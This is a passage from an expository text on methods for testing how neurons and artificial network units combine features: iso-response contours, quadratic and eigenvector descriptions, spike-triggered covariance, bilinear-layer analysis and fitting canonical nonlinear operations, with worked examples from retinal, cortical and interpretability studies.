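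These are the contours on which each of the five units responds at 0.5:

| Unit | Contour | Two points on it | Response halfway between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | straight line a + b = 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | straight line a + b = 1.5 | (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| ab | hyperbola ab = 0.5 | (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 0.56 |
| min(a, b) | right angle with its corner at (0.5, 0.5), opening away from (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 0.75 |
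| max(a, b) | right angle with its corner at (0.5, 0.5), opening towards (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |

The last column shows a quick version of the test. An experimenter finds two inputs that produce the same response and measures the response to their midpoint. If the contour is straight, the response stays the same. A strictly increasing output function can change the size of the difference between two responses but not which response is larger, so the thresholded sum passes this test and the product fails it, whichever such function comes last.

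Straight, parallel contours mean the unit computes a weighted sum of the two features as the experimenter measured them. Curved contours rule this out, but they do not prove an interaction. The unit a² + b² has circular contours, yet its I is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, because it squares each feature separately and then adds the results.

### The scale of each feature

If the experimenter plots a² and b² on the axes instead of a and b, the circular contours of a² + b² become straight lines. A similar change turns a product into a sum. For positive amounts,

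ab = exp(log a + log b),

so on logarithmic axes the product has straight contours, like those of a unit that adds its features and applies an exponential output function. The contours of a plain sum, which were straight before, are now curved. A change of units, such as from fractions to percentages, has no such effect because it stretches the whole axis evenly.

Measuring features a and b on a logarithmic scale does not change a unit's responses, and a response equal to their product is still not strictly additive. But if the output function is unknown, equal-response contours alone cannot show whether the unit multiplies a and b or adds log a and log b. Any claim that features interact before the output stage must therefore specify a measure for each feature, such as contrast or the logarithm of contrast. Preferably, the experimenter chooses these measures before seeing the responses.

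Some interactions can't be made additive by any strictly increasing rescaling of the features or the response. One example is a unit whose response rises with feature a when feature b is absent and falls with a when b is present. Another is a unit that outputs the minimum of a and b. When b is 0.2, a = 0.5 and a = 0.8 both give a response of 0.2, so an additive description would have to treat those two amounts of a as equal at every value of b. But when b is 0.9, they give different responses, 0.5 and 0.8.

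One contour is not enough to show whether features add up or interact, because some choice of scales can straighten almost any falling curve. A stronger test is whether the same two scales straighten the contours at several response levels.

### Holding a neuron's response constant

Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, describe how to measure such contours in living neurons. Their basic model has two stages of nonlinearity:

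r = N₂(N₁(s₁) + N₁(s₂)).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of two stimulus components and r is the response. N₁ acts on each component before the sum and determines the shape of the contours, whereas N₂ is the output nonlinearity and has no effect on the shape. The search resembles activation maximisation with a different goal. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* states it as finding

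x* = arg min d(f(x), c),

where c is the chosen response and d measures how far the neuron's response is from it. Repeating the search from different starting points yields different inputs with the same response.

Recording time is short, so the experiment runs in a closed loop, in which a computer detects the spikes after each stimulus and uses them to choose the next one:

1. Choose two stimulus components and a target response, such as six spikes.
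2. Fix the ratio of the components and vary their overall strength until the responses are close to the target.
3. Fit a line through these responses and read off the strength that would give the target on average.
4. Repeat with other ratios until the points trace out a contour.

Gollisch and Herz first illustrate the method with the auditory receptor neurons of locusts. Three hypotheses held that the firing rate of these neurons depends on a sound's amplitude, its energy, or its average absolute pressure. For two simultaneous tones, the amplitude hypothesis predicts straight contours, and the energy hypothesis predicts ellipses because energy depends on squared amplitudes. The pressure hypothesis predicts another curve, which the researchers computed numerically.

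Plotted by amplitude, the pairs of tones that made one neuron fire 175 times a second lay on an ellipse, and other firing rates gave larger or smaller copies of it. Squaring the amplitudes on both axes turns all of these ellipses into straight lines. This rescaling has a physical meaning because it replaces amplitude with energy. The energy model also predicted the neurons' responses to broad-band noise, which is better support than a good fit to the contours alone.

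Whether two inputs add linearly can also depend on their timing. In another locust experiment, the two components were clicks less than a millisecond apart, and the target was a 70 per cent chance of one spike. The contours were nearly straight for very short gaps and nearly circular for longer ones. In Gollisch and Herz's explanation, the vibrating eardrum adds up the pressures of clicks that arrive almost together, and the neuron then squares the sum. When the gap is longer, the first vibration has died down before the second click arrives, so the neuron squares each click separately and adds the squares.

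### Two halves of a receptive field

In *Closed-Loop Measurements of Iso-Response Stimuli Reveal Dynamic Nonlinear Stimulus Integration*, Bölinger and Gollisch (2012) applied the method to ganglion cells in isolated salamander retinas. These cells send the retina's output to the brain. They divided the centre of each cell's receptive field into two halves and briefly made each half darker or lighter than a grey background. The two features were the contrasts in the two halves. All the cells responded mainly to darkening. Measuring one contour took about 15 minutes.

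When the target was a fixed delay before the first spike, all the cells had similar contours. If one half darkened while the other brightened, the amount of brightening had almost no effect, so the contour there ran parallel to the axes. Where both halves darkened, the contour was roughly circular. So the cells seemed to cut off brightening with a threshold, square the darkening in each half, and add the results.

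Bölinger and Gollisch quantified a contour's shape by measuring how far it lies from the origin when both halves darken equally, then dividing this by the distance expected if the cell added the two contrasts. The ratio is 1 for a plain sum and 1.41 for a sum of squares, and the measured average was 1.38.

When the target was a number of spikes, 20 of the 45 cells had a ratio below 1. Their contours had a notch where the two contrasts were equal, so these cells needed unusually little contrast when both halves darkened together. Bölinger and Gollisch called them homogeneity detectors. A simulation suggested that the standard test for nonlinear summation, a striped pattern that repeatedly swaps light and dark, would not have distinguished them from other nonlinear cells.

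The notch could arise without an interaction, because a cell that added the square roots of the contrasts in the two halves would also have a notched contour. But two findings count against such a fixed formula. The same cells had rounded contours for the delay of the first spike, and the notch deepened when the target was a larger number of spikes, whereas adding square roots would give the same shape at every target. The researchers inferred that strong stimulation of one part of the field triggers suppression that begins only after the first spike.

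Bölinger and Gollisch tested two possible mechanisms. The first was that synapses weaken after being active. In that case, darkening one half shortly before the main stimulus should have reduced that half's sensitivity especially strongly in homogeneity detectors, but the loss was less local in these cells than in the others. The second was inhibition from neighbouring cells. When they blocked all inhibition in the retina with drugs, the ratio in the four homogeneity detectors they tested rose from 0.44–0.79 to 1.05–1.60, and the notch disappeared.

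The drugs also made the cells more sensitive, so the stimuli needed less contrast, and the lower contrast alone might have removed the notch. The researchers checked this by shrinking the stimulus until the cells needed about as much contrast as before, and the notch did not return. The contour gave the researchers a precise effect to test, though they could not have identified inhibition as the cause from the contour alone.

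They also looked for where in the retina the nonlinearity arises. They assigned the two contrasts to alternating squares of a checkerboard instead of to halves. The contours became nearly straight once the squares shrank to roughly the size of the receptive fields of bipolar cells, which pass signals from the light receptors to the ganglion cells. Gollisch and Herz concluded that bipolar cells add up light linearly, to a good approximation, and that the nonlinearity arises after that step.

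That conclusion now looks too general. Schreyer and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear spatial integration in retinal bipolar cells*, recorded from inside salamander bipolar cells and found that many of them combine light nonlinearly. These nonlinearities also made ganglion cells sensitive to patterns finer than a bipolar cell's receptive field.

With three features, the contours become surfaces. In an experiment that Gollisch and Herz review, Horwitz and Hass varied the colour of moving gratings and measured surfaces of equal response in the primary visual cortex of macaques. The three axes were derived from the activations of the eye's three types of cone. For some neurons the surface was a plane, so they add up cone signals linearly. For others it was curved, and an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid (a surface that opens outward) fitted it much better than a plane.

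The method requires the experimenter to choose the two components, and Gollisch and Herz acknowledge that this assumes they correspond to meaningful, separate inputs to the neuron. The search also relies on the response rising steadily with stimulus strength. Bölinger and Gollisch used only cells with large, easily detected spikes, which may have biased the sample towards certain cell types.

### Curvature in sparse-coding and deep networks

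A unit in the first layer of an ordinary artificial network computes N(w·x), so its contours are always straight. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, compared such units with units that inhibit one another. In a *sparse coding* network, a few active units represent each image, and units with overlapping weights compete. The input to unit k settles at

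uₖ = wₖ·x − Σ (wₖ·wₙ)aₙ,

where the sum runs over all the other units, wₙ is the weight vector of unit n and aₙ is its activity. A unit's activity is the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold, or 0 if it does not.

In a network of two units with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 0, the second unit is silent for inputs (x₁, x₂) with x₁ positive and x₂ at or below 0, and the first responds with x₁. When x₂ is above 0, the second unit becomes active and inhibits the first, which settles at x₁ − 0.75x₂ as long as this is positive. The first unit thus gives 1 at (1, 0) but only 0.7 at (1, 0.4), where it would also give 1 without inhibition. At x₂ = 0.4, x₁ has to rise to 1.3 to bring the response back to 1. The contour for a response of 1 is therefore straight as far as (1, 0) and then bends away from the origin.

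In *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*, Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016) interpret contours that curve outward, away from the origin, as a sign of greater selectivity, because the response drops as the input moves sideways from the preferred stimulus. They interpret contours that curve inward as a sign of tolerance, as in the energy model of a complex cell. They propose that this geometry can describe many effects that usually have separate explanations, such as the drop in some cells' responses when a line becomes too long. Their simulations of sparse coding produced outward curvature, but standard sparse coding does not produce inward curvature, so it does not explain the tolerance of complex cells.

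*Understanding neurons using response geometry* (2021) compares units that have the same preferred image but different contours. Adding noise at right angles to that image doesn't change the response of a unit with straight contours, but a unit with outward contours responds less as more noise is added. A label based on their shared image would fit the second unit much better than the first.

Paiton and colleagues measured how units' response contours curve. For each of 100 units, they took 600 flat cross-sections through the space of images and computed the unit's response to 900 images in each. One axis of every cross-section was the unit's own weight vector. The other axis was random in half of the cross-sections and derived from a second unit's weights in the rest. The contours curved outward in nearly all cross-sections, and more strongly in networks with more units per pixel.

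The curvature also affected responses to natural images. Paiton and colleagues counted how many of 100,000 image patches drove a unit to at least half of its maximum response. Units in the sparse coding network responded this strongly to fewer patches than linear units with identical weights did.

They also report that an image classifier with a sparse coding layer was harder to fool than a control network. In all but one comparison, an attacker had to change the images more to make it give a confident wrong answer. They attribute this to the curved contours, but the two networks were also trained differently. The control network's first layer learned from labelled images together with the rest of the classifier, while the sparse coding layer learned without labels. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of training.

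Deep networks can produce curved contours without inhibition within a layer. For instance, a network can compute the minimum of a and b as a − max(0, a − b), using one ordinary thresholded unit and a subtraction. Paiton and colleagues note that stacked layers can produce curvature in this way. Wang and Ponce's measurements in ResNet50 also concern surfaces of equal response, but they describe how the response falls around a peak and do not test whether two chosen features add up.

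### Running the tests on an artificial unit

Artificial networks avoid most of the difficulties of recording from neurons. A neuron's spike count varies from one presentation to the next, and I combines four averages, so if each average has an independent error of one spike, I has an error of two spikes. A trained network normally gives the same output every time for the same image, so four runs are enough to calculate I for the chosen images without sampling error. A researcher can also run a grid of 101 × 101 combinations and draw every contour, instead of searching for one contour at a time.

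It is also possible to read a unit's value before the output nonlinearity. For the thresholded sum this value is a + b − 1, and its interaction contrast is

1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0,

so the apparent interaction disappears without any need for contours. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* uses the same advantage in a detailed simulation of a brain cell. The researchers stimulated pairs of the cell's branches at various strengths and read the voltage at the cell body, below the level at which it would fire.

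Reading a deep unit's value before the last step removes only the last of its many nonlinearities. In an artificial network, a researcher can repeat the test at each layer to see where an interaction first appears, whereas Gollisch and Herz had to choose coarse and fine stimuli to separate successive stages in a neuron. The mixed second derivative is a poor tool for this in networks built from simple thresholds, because their responses are made of flat pieces, like those of the minimum. This derivative, taken with respect to the pixels, is zero almost everywhere, so the researcher has to compare inputs that differ by larger amounts.

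Constructing those inputs is difficult. Pasting a snout into a photograph also covers part of the face and adds new edges, and the value of I includes the effects of both. Varying two directions in an earlier layer's activations avoids the pasting but may produce combinations that no real image would cause. The researcher also has to decide what counts as half a snout. Fading it to half its contrast and covering half its area are both reasonable, but they can give contours of different shapes for the same unit.

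## Quadratic descriptions of a unit

The interaction contrast tests two features that an experimenter has already chosen. A quadratic description covers all pairs of inputs at once, and the features come out of the calculation. It approximates a unit's response by

f(x) ≈ c + b·x + xᵀQx.

The constant c and the weights b are the same as in a linear unit. Q is a matrix, a square table with one entry Qᵢⱼ for each pair of inputs, and xᵀQx is the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, we can always choose Q so that Qᵢⱼ = Qⱼᵢ. The mixed second derivative for inputs i and j is then 2Qᵢⱼ for all x, so two inputs of a purely quadratic unit interact exactly when Qᵢⱼ is not zero.

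For an image of 784 pixels, Q has 307,720 different entries, too many to inspect one by one. Its eigenvectors give a shorter description.

### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q stretches or flips but does not turn, so that Qv = μv. The number μ is its eigenvalue. With n inputs there are n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and if each has norm 1,

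xᵀQx = μ₁(v₁·x)² + … + μₙ(vₙ·x)².

Each term measures how much of one pattern the input contains, squares that amount and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. Adding the pattern to a blank input raises the quadratic term if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. If the eigenvalue is zero, the pattern has no effect on the quadratic term, although it may still change the linear term b·x. Because the amount is squared, swapping light and dark in the pattern does not change its contribution to the quadratic term.

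The eigenvectors need not be the features that the unit combines. For the unit ab, Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are +½ along (1, 1)/√2 and −½ along (1, −1)/√2, which corresponds to

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

The eigenvectors correctly show that the sum of the two features excites the unit and their difference suppresses it, but they don't make it obvious that the unit multiplies a by b. When Q has one positive and one negative eigenvalue and all others are zero, we can recover the two factors by multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, then taking the sum and difference of the results. Here the scaled eigenvectors are (½, ½) and (½, −½). Their sum is (1, 0), which stands for a, and their difference is (0, 1), which stands for b.

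Q is also ambiguous for the energy model of a complex cell, whose response is the same at every phase. The model's two filters, g₁ and g₂, both have eigenvalue 1, and the other 782 eigenvalues are 0. Any two perpendicular patterns of norm 1 in the plane of g₁ and g₂ are equally good eigenvectors, so a computer returns an arbitrary pair. Q also does not determine the number of filters. The squared responses of three Gabor filters with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees add up to 1.5 times the response of the two-filter model for every input, so the two models have the same Q apart from that factor.

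*On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) describes this ambiguity for quadratic units in general. Every quadratic unit is equivalent to a small network that squares the outputs of linear filters, adds the squares from excitatory filters, subtracts those from suppressive filters, and adds a linear function of the input. If the filters are suitably scaled, rotating the excitatory ones among themselves, or the suppressive ones among themselves, gives a different network with identical responses.

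Eigenvalues can still separate units that the interaction contrast cannot. A quadratic that treats a and b alike has four free numbers, so a unit's responses at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) determine it. For the five units that share a preferred stimulus, this gives:

| Unit | Eigenvalue along (1, 1)/√2 | Eigenvalue along (1, −1)/√2 | Quadratic's value at (0.8, 0.4) | Unit's response at (0.8, 0.4) |
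|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| min(a, b) | 0 | −1 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| ab | +½ | −½ | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | +1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | +1 | 0.68 | 0.8 |

The minimum, the product and the thresholded sum all have an interaction contrast of 1, but their eigenvalues differ. The thresholded sum has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along the weights of the sum. Any unit that applies an output nonlinearity to one weighted sum gives this pattern, so when the pattern appears, the features may interact only at the output.

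The last two columns show the limits of the quadratic description. It is exact for the average and the product but not for the other three units, which have creases that a quadratic cannot reproduce. The minimum, for example, equals (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2, and the quadratic replaces |a − b| with (a − b)², which turns the crease into a smooth ridge.

### The preferred stimulus of a quadratic unit

Berkes and Wiskott also give a procedure that finds a quadratic unit's highest response among all inputs of norm r, with no risk of stopping at a local peak. At the peak, the input has the form

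x* = Σ (vᵢ·b)/(λ − 2μᵢ) vᵢ,

where λ is a number at least as large as twice the top eigenvalue. The norm of x* shrinks steadily as λ grows, so a computer can home in on the value of λ that gives norm r by repeatedly halving an interval.

The preferred stimulus depends on the norm r. At low contrast the linear term dominates and the preferred stimulus resembles b, while at high contrast it approaches the top eigenvector. For the unit x₁ + x₂², the preferred stimulus is (0.4, 0) at norm 0.4, (0.5, ±0.87) at norm 1, and (0.5, ±9.99) at norm 10. Researchers who study this unit at different contrasts would therefore report different preferred stimuli. Berkes and Wiskott usually set r to the average norm of the inputs.

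They then ask which changes to the preferred stimulus the unit tolerates best. With the norm fixed, the response normally falls in every direction from the peak. The exception is a unit like the energy model, which has no linear term and two equal top eigenvalues. So they rank directions by how slowly the response falls. Without a linear term, the response after turning the input by an angle α from v₁ towards vᵢ is

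r²(μ₁cos²α + μᵢsin²α).

The response therefore falls most slowly when the preferred stimulus is rotated towards the eigenvector with the second-highest eigenvalue. Rotating it towards a pattern that has no effect on the unit, with eigenvalue 0, reduces the response to 80 per cent of the maximum at 27 degrees. A direction thus shows that the added pattern itself excites the unit only if the response stays above 80 per cent beyond 27 degrees.

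Berkes and Wiskott applied these tools to 50 quadratic units trained on 16 × 16 pixel patches of natural images. The patches came from a window that moved, turned and zoomed across each image, and training favoured units whose output changed slowly. In one unit the top two eigenvectors were Gabor patches a quarter of a cycle apart, with eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54 (on a scale twice that of Q). Turning the preferred stimulus by 90 degrees in one direction in stimulus space shifted its phase and kept 99.6 per cent of the response. Turning it in another direction changed its orientation, and the response fell below 80 per cent at 55 degrees. The eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, −5.00 and −4.96, were Gabor patches at right angles to the preferred orientation, so stripes at that angle suppress the unit.

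Every unit has 49 such directions, and some will look tolerant by chance. As a control, the researchers generated 50,000 random quadratic units whose outputs had the same mean and variance. Measured against this control, 28 per cent of the directions in the trained units were significantly tolerant, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three such directions. The most tolerant directions could often be interpreted by eye as changes in position, size, orientation or curvature.

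Berkes and Wiskott also warn that if real inputs rarely resemble the unit's preferred stimulus, quite different stimuli may account for most of its activity.

### Estimating filters from a neuron's spikes

To describe a living neuron this way, an experimenter has to infer the filters from its spikes. *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, reviews methods for a model in which a few linear filters process the stimulus and a nonlinear rule turns their outputs into a firing rate. The experimenter shows a long series of random patterns and collects the ones that came just before a spike. If the neuron has one linear filter, the average of these patterns, called the *spike-triggered average*, recovers it. For the energy model the average is blank, because each pattern and its negative cause equally many spikes and cancel out.

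*Spike-triggered covariance* measures the spread of the collected patterns instead of their average. Suppose the stimuli are Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, and the energy model's output sets the firing rate. The patterns that precede spikes then have variance 2 along g₁ and g₂, because strong stripes of either sign trigger spikes, and variance 1 in every other direction. If the unit also has a suppressive pattern, the variance along it falls below 1, because spikes occur mostly when little of that pattern is present. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix give both kinds of direction.

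When the noise is Gaussian and the average is blank, the change in variance along a direction equals the response's average second derivative in that direction, divided by the average response. The method therefore estimates the curvature averaged over all the stimuli, whereas a Taylor expansion gives the curvature at one point.

Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, used the spike-triggered average and covariance to study 18 simple and 41 complex cells. They showed random light and dark bars at each cell's preferred orientation and analysed the 160 milliseconds before each spike, so each filter varies over both position and time. Standard models have one filter for a simple cell and two for a complex cell. They found one to three additional excitatory filters in every simple cell, and more than two excitatory filters in many complex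 cells. One complex cell had seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters, as well as a weak spike-triggered average.

Suppressive filters appeared in 41 of the 59 cells. In direction-selective cells, they typically responded most strongly to motion opposite to the cell's preferred direction. In the 41 cells with suppressive filters, suppression cut the response to the strongest excitatory stimulus by 63 per cent on average.

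A covariance analysis could produce spurious filters, so Rust and colleagues tested some of them by playing them back to the neurons as films. One complex cell responded strongly to its sixth filter, as the full model had predicted, whereas the energy model had predicted only a weak response. Adding a suppressive filter to an excitatory one reduced the response.

The counts are lower bounds, because the analysis finds more filters when it has more spikes. Each cell was also shown bars of only one orientation, so the analysis could not detect suppression by other orientations. The data determine the set of all mixtures of the filters, but any other filters that span the same set can describe the cell equally well, as with the energy model's two Gabor patches, so the filters are not parts of the circuit.

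A quadratic only partly described how the filters combined. For pairs of filters from the covariance analysis, the contours of equal firing were close to ellipses, as a weighted sum of squares predicts. But the filter from the spike-triggered average affected firing only when its output was positive. Suppression mostly divided the excitatory signal, which a quadratic can only approximate because its negative terms subtract.

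### Expanding a fitted network

Spike-triggered analysis works best with random stimuli, which are awkward to use while an animal is behaving naturally. Costabile, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks*, use a digital twin instead. In their method, MINE, the twin is a small convolutional network that receives the last ten seconds or so of stimuli and behaviour. MINE then expands the network around the average input x₀:

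f(x₀ + d) ≈ f(x₀) + J·d + ½dᵀHd.

J is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, so ½H corresponds to Q. The researchers used a smooth activation function because simple thresholds would make H zero almost everywhere.

The test used a simulated neuron with two filters. The output of one filter went through an asymmetric function, so that filter should appear in J, and the output of the other went through a symmetric function, so it should appear as an eigenvector of H. With random noise as the stimulus, MINE and a quadratic fitted directly to the data both recovered the filters almost perfectly. With slowly varying stimuli, which are closer to natural conditions, MINE still succeeded but an ordinary direct fit failed. A direct fit with a strong penalty on large coefficients did almost as well as MINE, so the network is convenient for finding Q but not necessary.

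The expansion also gives a rough measure of how nonlinear a neuron is. Costabile and colleagues compare the network's output with the expansion cut off after the linear term and after the quadratic term. In widefield recordings from mouse cortex, the linear term explained at least 80 per cent of the variance in 97 per cent of the components they had fitted. They warn that each component blends hundreds of thousands of neurons, and this averaging may hide the nonlinearity of individual cells.

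One of their test functions, tanh²(x³), shows how badly a local expansion can fail. It behaves like x⁶ near zero, so its first and second derivatives are zero there, and a quadratic expansion at that point predicts no response to any input. Yet the function is 0.58 at x = 1 and almost 1 at x = 1.5. A local expansion can also fail when a unit has a threshold. For max(0, a + b − 1), the expansion around (1, 1) is the linear function a + b − 1, which has no interaction between a and b and predicts −1 at (0, 0), where the true response is 0.

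To find out which inputs matter, MINE therefore repeats the expansion at many points, then removes one term and measures how much explained variance is lost. For a simulated neuron that multiplied two transformed stimuli, the full expansions explained 98 per cent of the changes in the network's output. Removing the interaction between the stimuli lowered this to 89 per cent, and removing the term for the first stimulus alone lowered it to 59 per cent. Around any point away from zero, a product also has a large linear part, so the smaller loss from removing the interaction does not mean the neuron mostly adds. Near a = b = 0.5, for instance, a small rise in a alone raises the product ab by half as much, and the interaction contributes only when both a and b change.

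In larval zebrafish exposed to changing heat, MINE or a linear model could predict the activity of about 42,000 of the 433,000 active neurons. For 40 per cent of these, only MINE succeeded. The interaction terms were so small that the researchers left them out when sorting the neurons into types. The fish data show that a flexible model finds neurons that a linear model misses, but they hardly test whether the Hessian identifies interactions in real cells.

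### Reading Q from the weights of a bilinear layer

For one kind of artificial layer the quadratic description is exact. Many language models use *gated linear units*, which compute two weighted sums of the input, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the results. A *bilinear* layer leaves out the nonlinear function, so each hidden unit computes

(w·x)(v·x).

With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), this is the product ab. An output of the layer is a weighted sum of such products, so its Q is the sum of their matrices with the same weights. Computing Q this way requires no data or fitting, and the formula holds for every input.

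In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They computed Q for each class score and displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the first two excitatory eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two matched the bottom curve. The suppressive eigenvectors matched features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing classifier, most of the leading eigenvectors detected local edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

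Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. The eigenvectors were less clear when the networks were trained without noise added to the inputs, and they had weight on outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting.

The researchers checked the method on a task with a known answer, in which the network had to accept images that resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its negative. A single eigenvector was enough to solve the task, and it looked like the target. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared filter responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

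Only a few eigenvalues were large. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. This shows that the discarded terms rarely change which digit scores highest, but they could still change the scores themselves, which a description of the response function would need to get right.

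The earlier paper also shows how a single eigenvector can mislead. For the digit 1, the three images that most activated the leading excitatory eigenvector were all 4s, so a caption based on those images would have named the wrong digit. The researchers expect a suppressive eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image to cancel this response.

Pearce and colleagues then studied a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. To get meaningful outputs, they used directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as combinations of a few active features. One such output favours words like "good" when the text contains a negation such as "not" and the model would otherwise favour a negative word. Neither the negation nor the negative sentiment has much effect alone. The output's Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66,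 close to the equal and opposite pair of the product ab. Each input feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the contributions cancel. When both features are present, they mainly activate the positive eigenvector.

The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, and its two eigenvectors predict the output only moderately well (a correlation of 0.66). Across many outputs in three language models, two eigenvectors usually gave a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs on which the output was active, and correlations were generally lower on inactive inputs.

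### Quadratic approximations of ordinary layers

Pearce and colleagues note that competitive language models mostly use gated units that keep the nonlinear function, and that these perform slightly better than bilinear ones. The earlier paper reports converting TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear version with little additional training data. But an exact description of the bilinear version's layers does not exactly describe the original's.

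*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) leaves the network unchanged and computes the quadratic that best approximates it. The method minimises the average squared error over a chosen distribution of inputs, rather than matching the network at a single point. If the inputs are Gaussian, formulas give the quadratic directly from the weights. In the simplest case, with independent inputs of variance 1, Q is half of the average second derivative. A crease contributes to this average even though the second derivative is zero on both sides of it, which is why the method works for thresholded units and a Taylor expansion does not.

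How well it works depends on the threshold. Take the unit max(0, u − t), where u is a weighted sum of the inputs that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best approximations explain these percentages of the variance in its response:

| Threshold t | Inputs that activate the unit (%) | Best linear function (%) | Best quadratic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 73 | 97 |
| 1 | 16 | 37 | 80 |
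| 2 | 2 | 9 | 35 |

A quadratic therefore fits a unit that is active half of the time far better than one that responds to a few inputs. It is also inaccurate at extreme values of u. For t = 0, the best quadratic is about 0.2 + 0.5u + 0.2u², which gives 1.4 at u = −4, where the unit's output is 0.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a network with one hidden layer of thresholded units, trained on handwritten digits. The quadratic explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial inputs, which were drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to each digit and look much like real digits. Each output adds up many hidden units, so this figure doesn't mean that a quadratic describes each hidden unit equally well.

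They also tracked how well the approximations fit during training. After 500 to 1,000 steps, the linear approximation began to fit much worse, while the quadratic one continued to fit about as well as before. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns features that depend on pairs of pixels.

To check whether the approximation reflects what the network uses, they removed from the images the ten directions in pixel space, out of 784, on which the linear approximation depends. Removing four brought the network's accuracy below 50 per cent, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, though people could still read the digits. Because they chose the directions from the linear approximation, this is strong evidence for b but weak evidence for Q.

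Finding the best quadratic for general Gaussian inputs requires the covariances among all 307,720 products of pixels, which is about 95 billion numbers. Even for these small images, Belrose and Rigg had to start from the solution for independent pixels and adjust it by training on samples. Computing cubic terms is infeasible for layers with tens of thousands of inputs. Belrose and Rigg also acknowledge that their method is of little use where the best quadratic is a poor approximation.

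They have not yet applied it to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers stack layers, and two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, so a single Q no longer describes the final output. For a two-layer digit classifier, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg treated each eigenvector of the second layer as an output of the first layer and decomposed it again. This produces a tree of eigenvectors that grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they don't expect the full tree to be useful for very large models.

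## Fitting standard nonlinear operations to a unit

A quadratic description does not require a researcher to guess what a unit computes, but it has a very large number of coefficients and fits poorly to units that respond rarely. A researcher can instead guess a short list of standard operations, such as thresholding a sum, taking a maximum or multiplying. The researcher then fits each operation to some of the unit's responses and keeps the simplest one that also predicts the remaining responses. Neuroscientists call such an operation *canonical* if it seems to recur in many parts of the brain. This approach has no established name, and the studies that use it differ in their statistics.

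### The usual candidates

The table lists the common operations for combining two features present in amounts a and b. In practice, each formula also has free parameters, such as weights, thresholds and exponents, which the table sets to simple values.

| Operation | Formula | Response at (1, ½) | Response at (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Energy | a² + b² | 1.25 | 0.5 |
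| Maximum | max(a, b) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Soft maximum | (a³ + b³)/(a² + b²) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | ab | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gating | a · b/(1 + e^(−b)) | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Divisive normalisation | a²/(¼ + a² + b²) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

*Gating* is the operation of a gated linear unit, here with b as the gate. In *divisive normalisation*, a drives the unit, while the combined activity of a and b divides its response. Feature b therefore produces no response on its own but weakens the response to a. The constant ¼ is the square of the *semi-saturation constant*, here ½, which is the value of a at which the response reaches half its maximum when b is absent.

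The soft maximum is one of a series of functions with exponent q + 1 in the numerator and q in the denominator. The function is the plain average when q is 0 and approaches the true maximum as q grows. For inputs of 1 and ½, it gives 0.75, 0.83, 0.9 and 0.97 when q is 0, 1, 2 and 4.

Kouh and Poggio (2008), in *A Canonical Neural Circuit for Cortical Nonlinear Operations*, proposed that one circuit could perform several of these operations. Its output is

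y = Σ wᵢxᵢ^p / (k + (Σ xᵢ^q)^r),

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the numerator collects excitation and the denominator collects inhibition that divides it. The exponents determine the operation:

- **r = 0:** the denominator is constant, so p = 1 gives a weighted sum and p = 2 gives the energy model.
- **p = q and r = 1:** divisive normalisation.
- **p = q + 1, r = 1 and k near 0:** the soft maximum, if the weights are equal.
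- **p = 1, q = 2, r = ½ and k near 0:** a weighted sum divided by the norm of the input.

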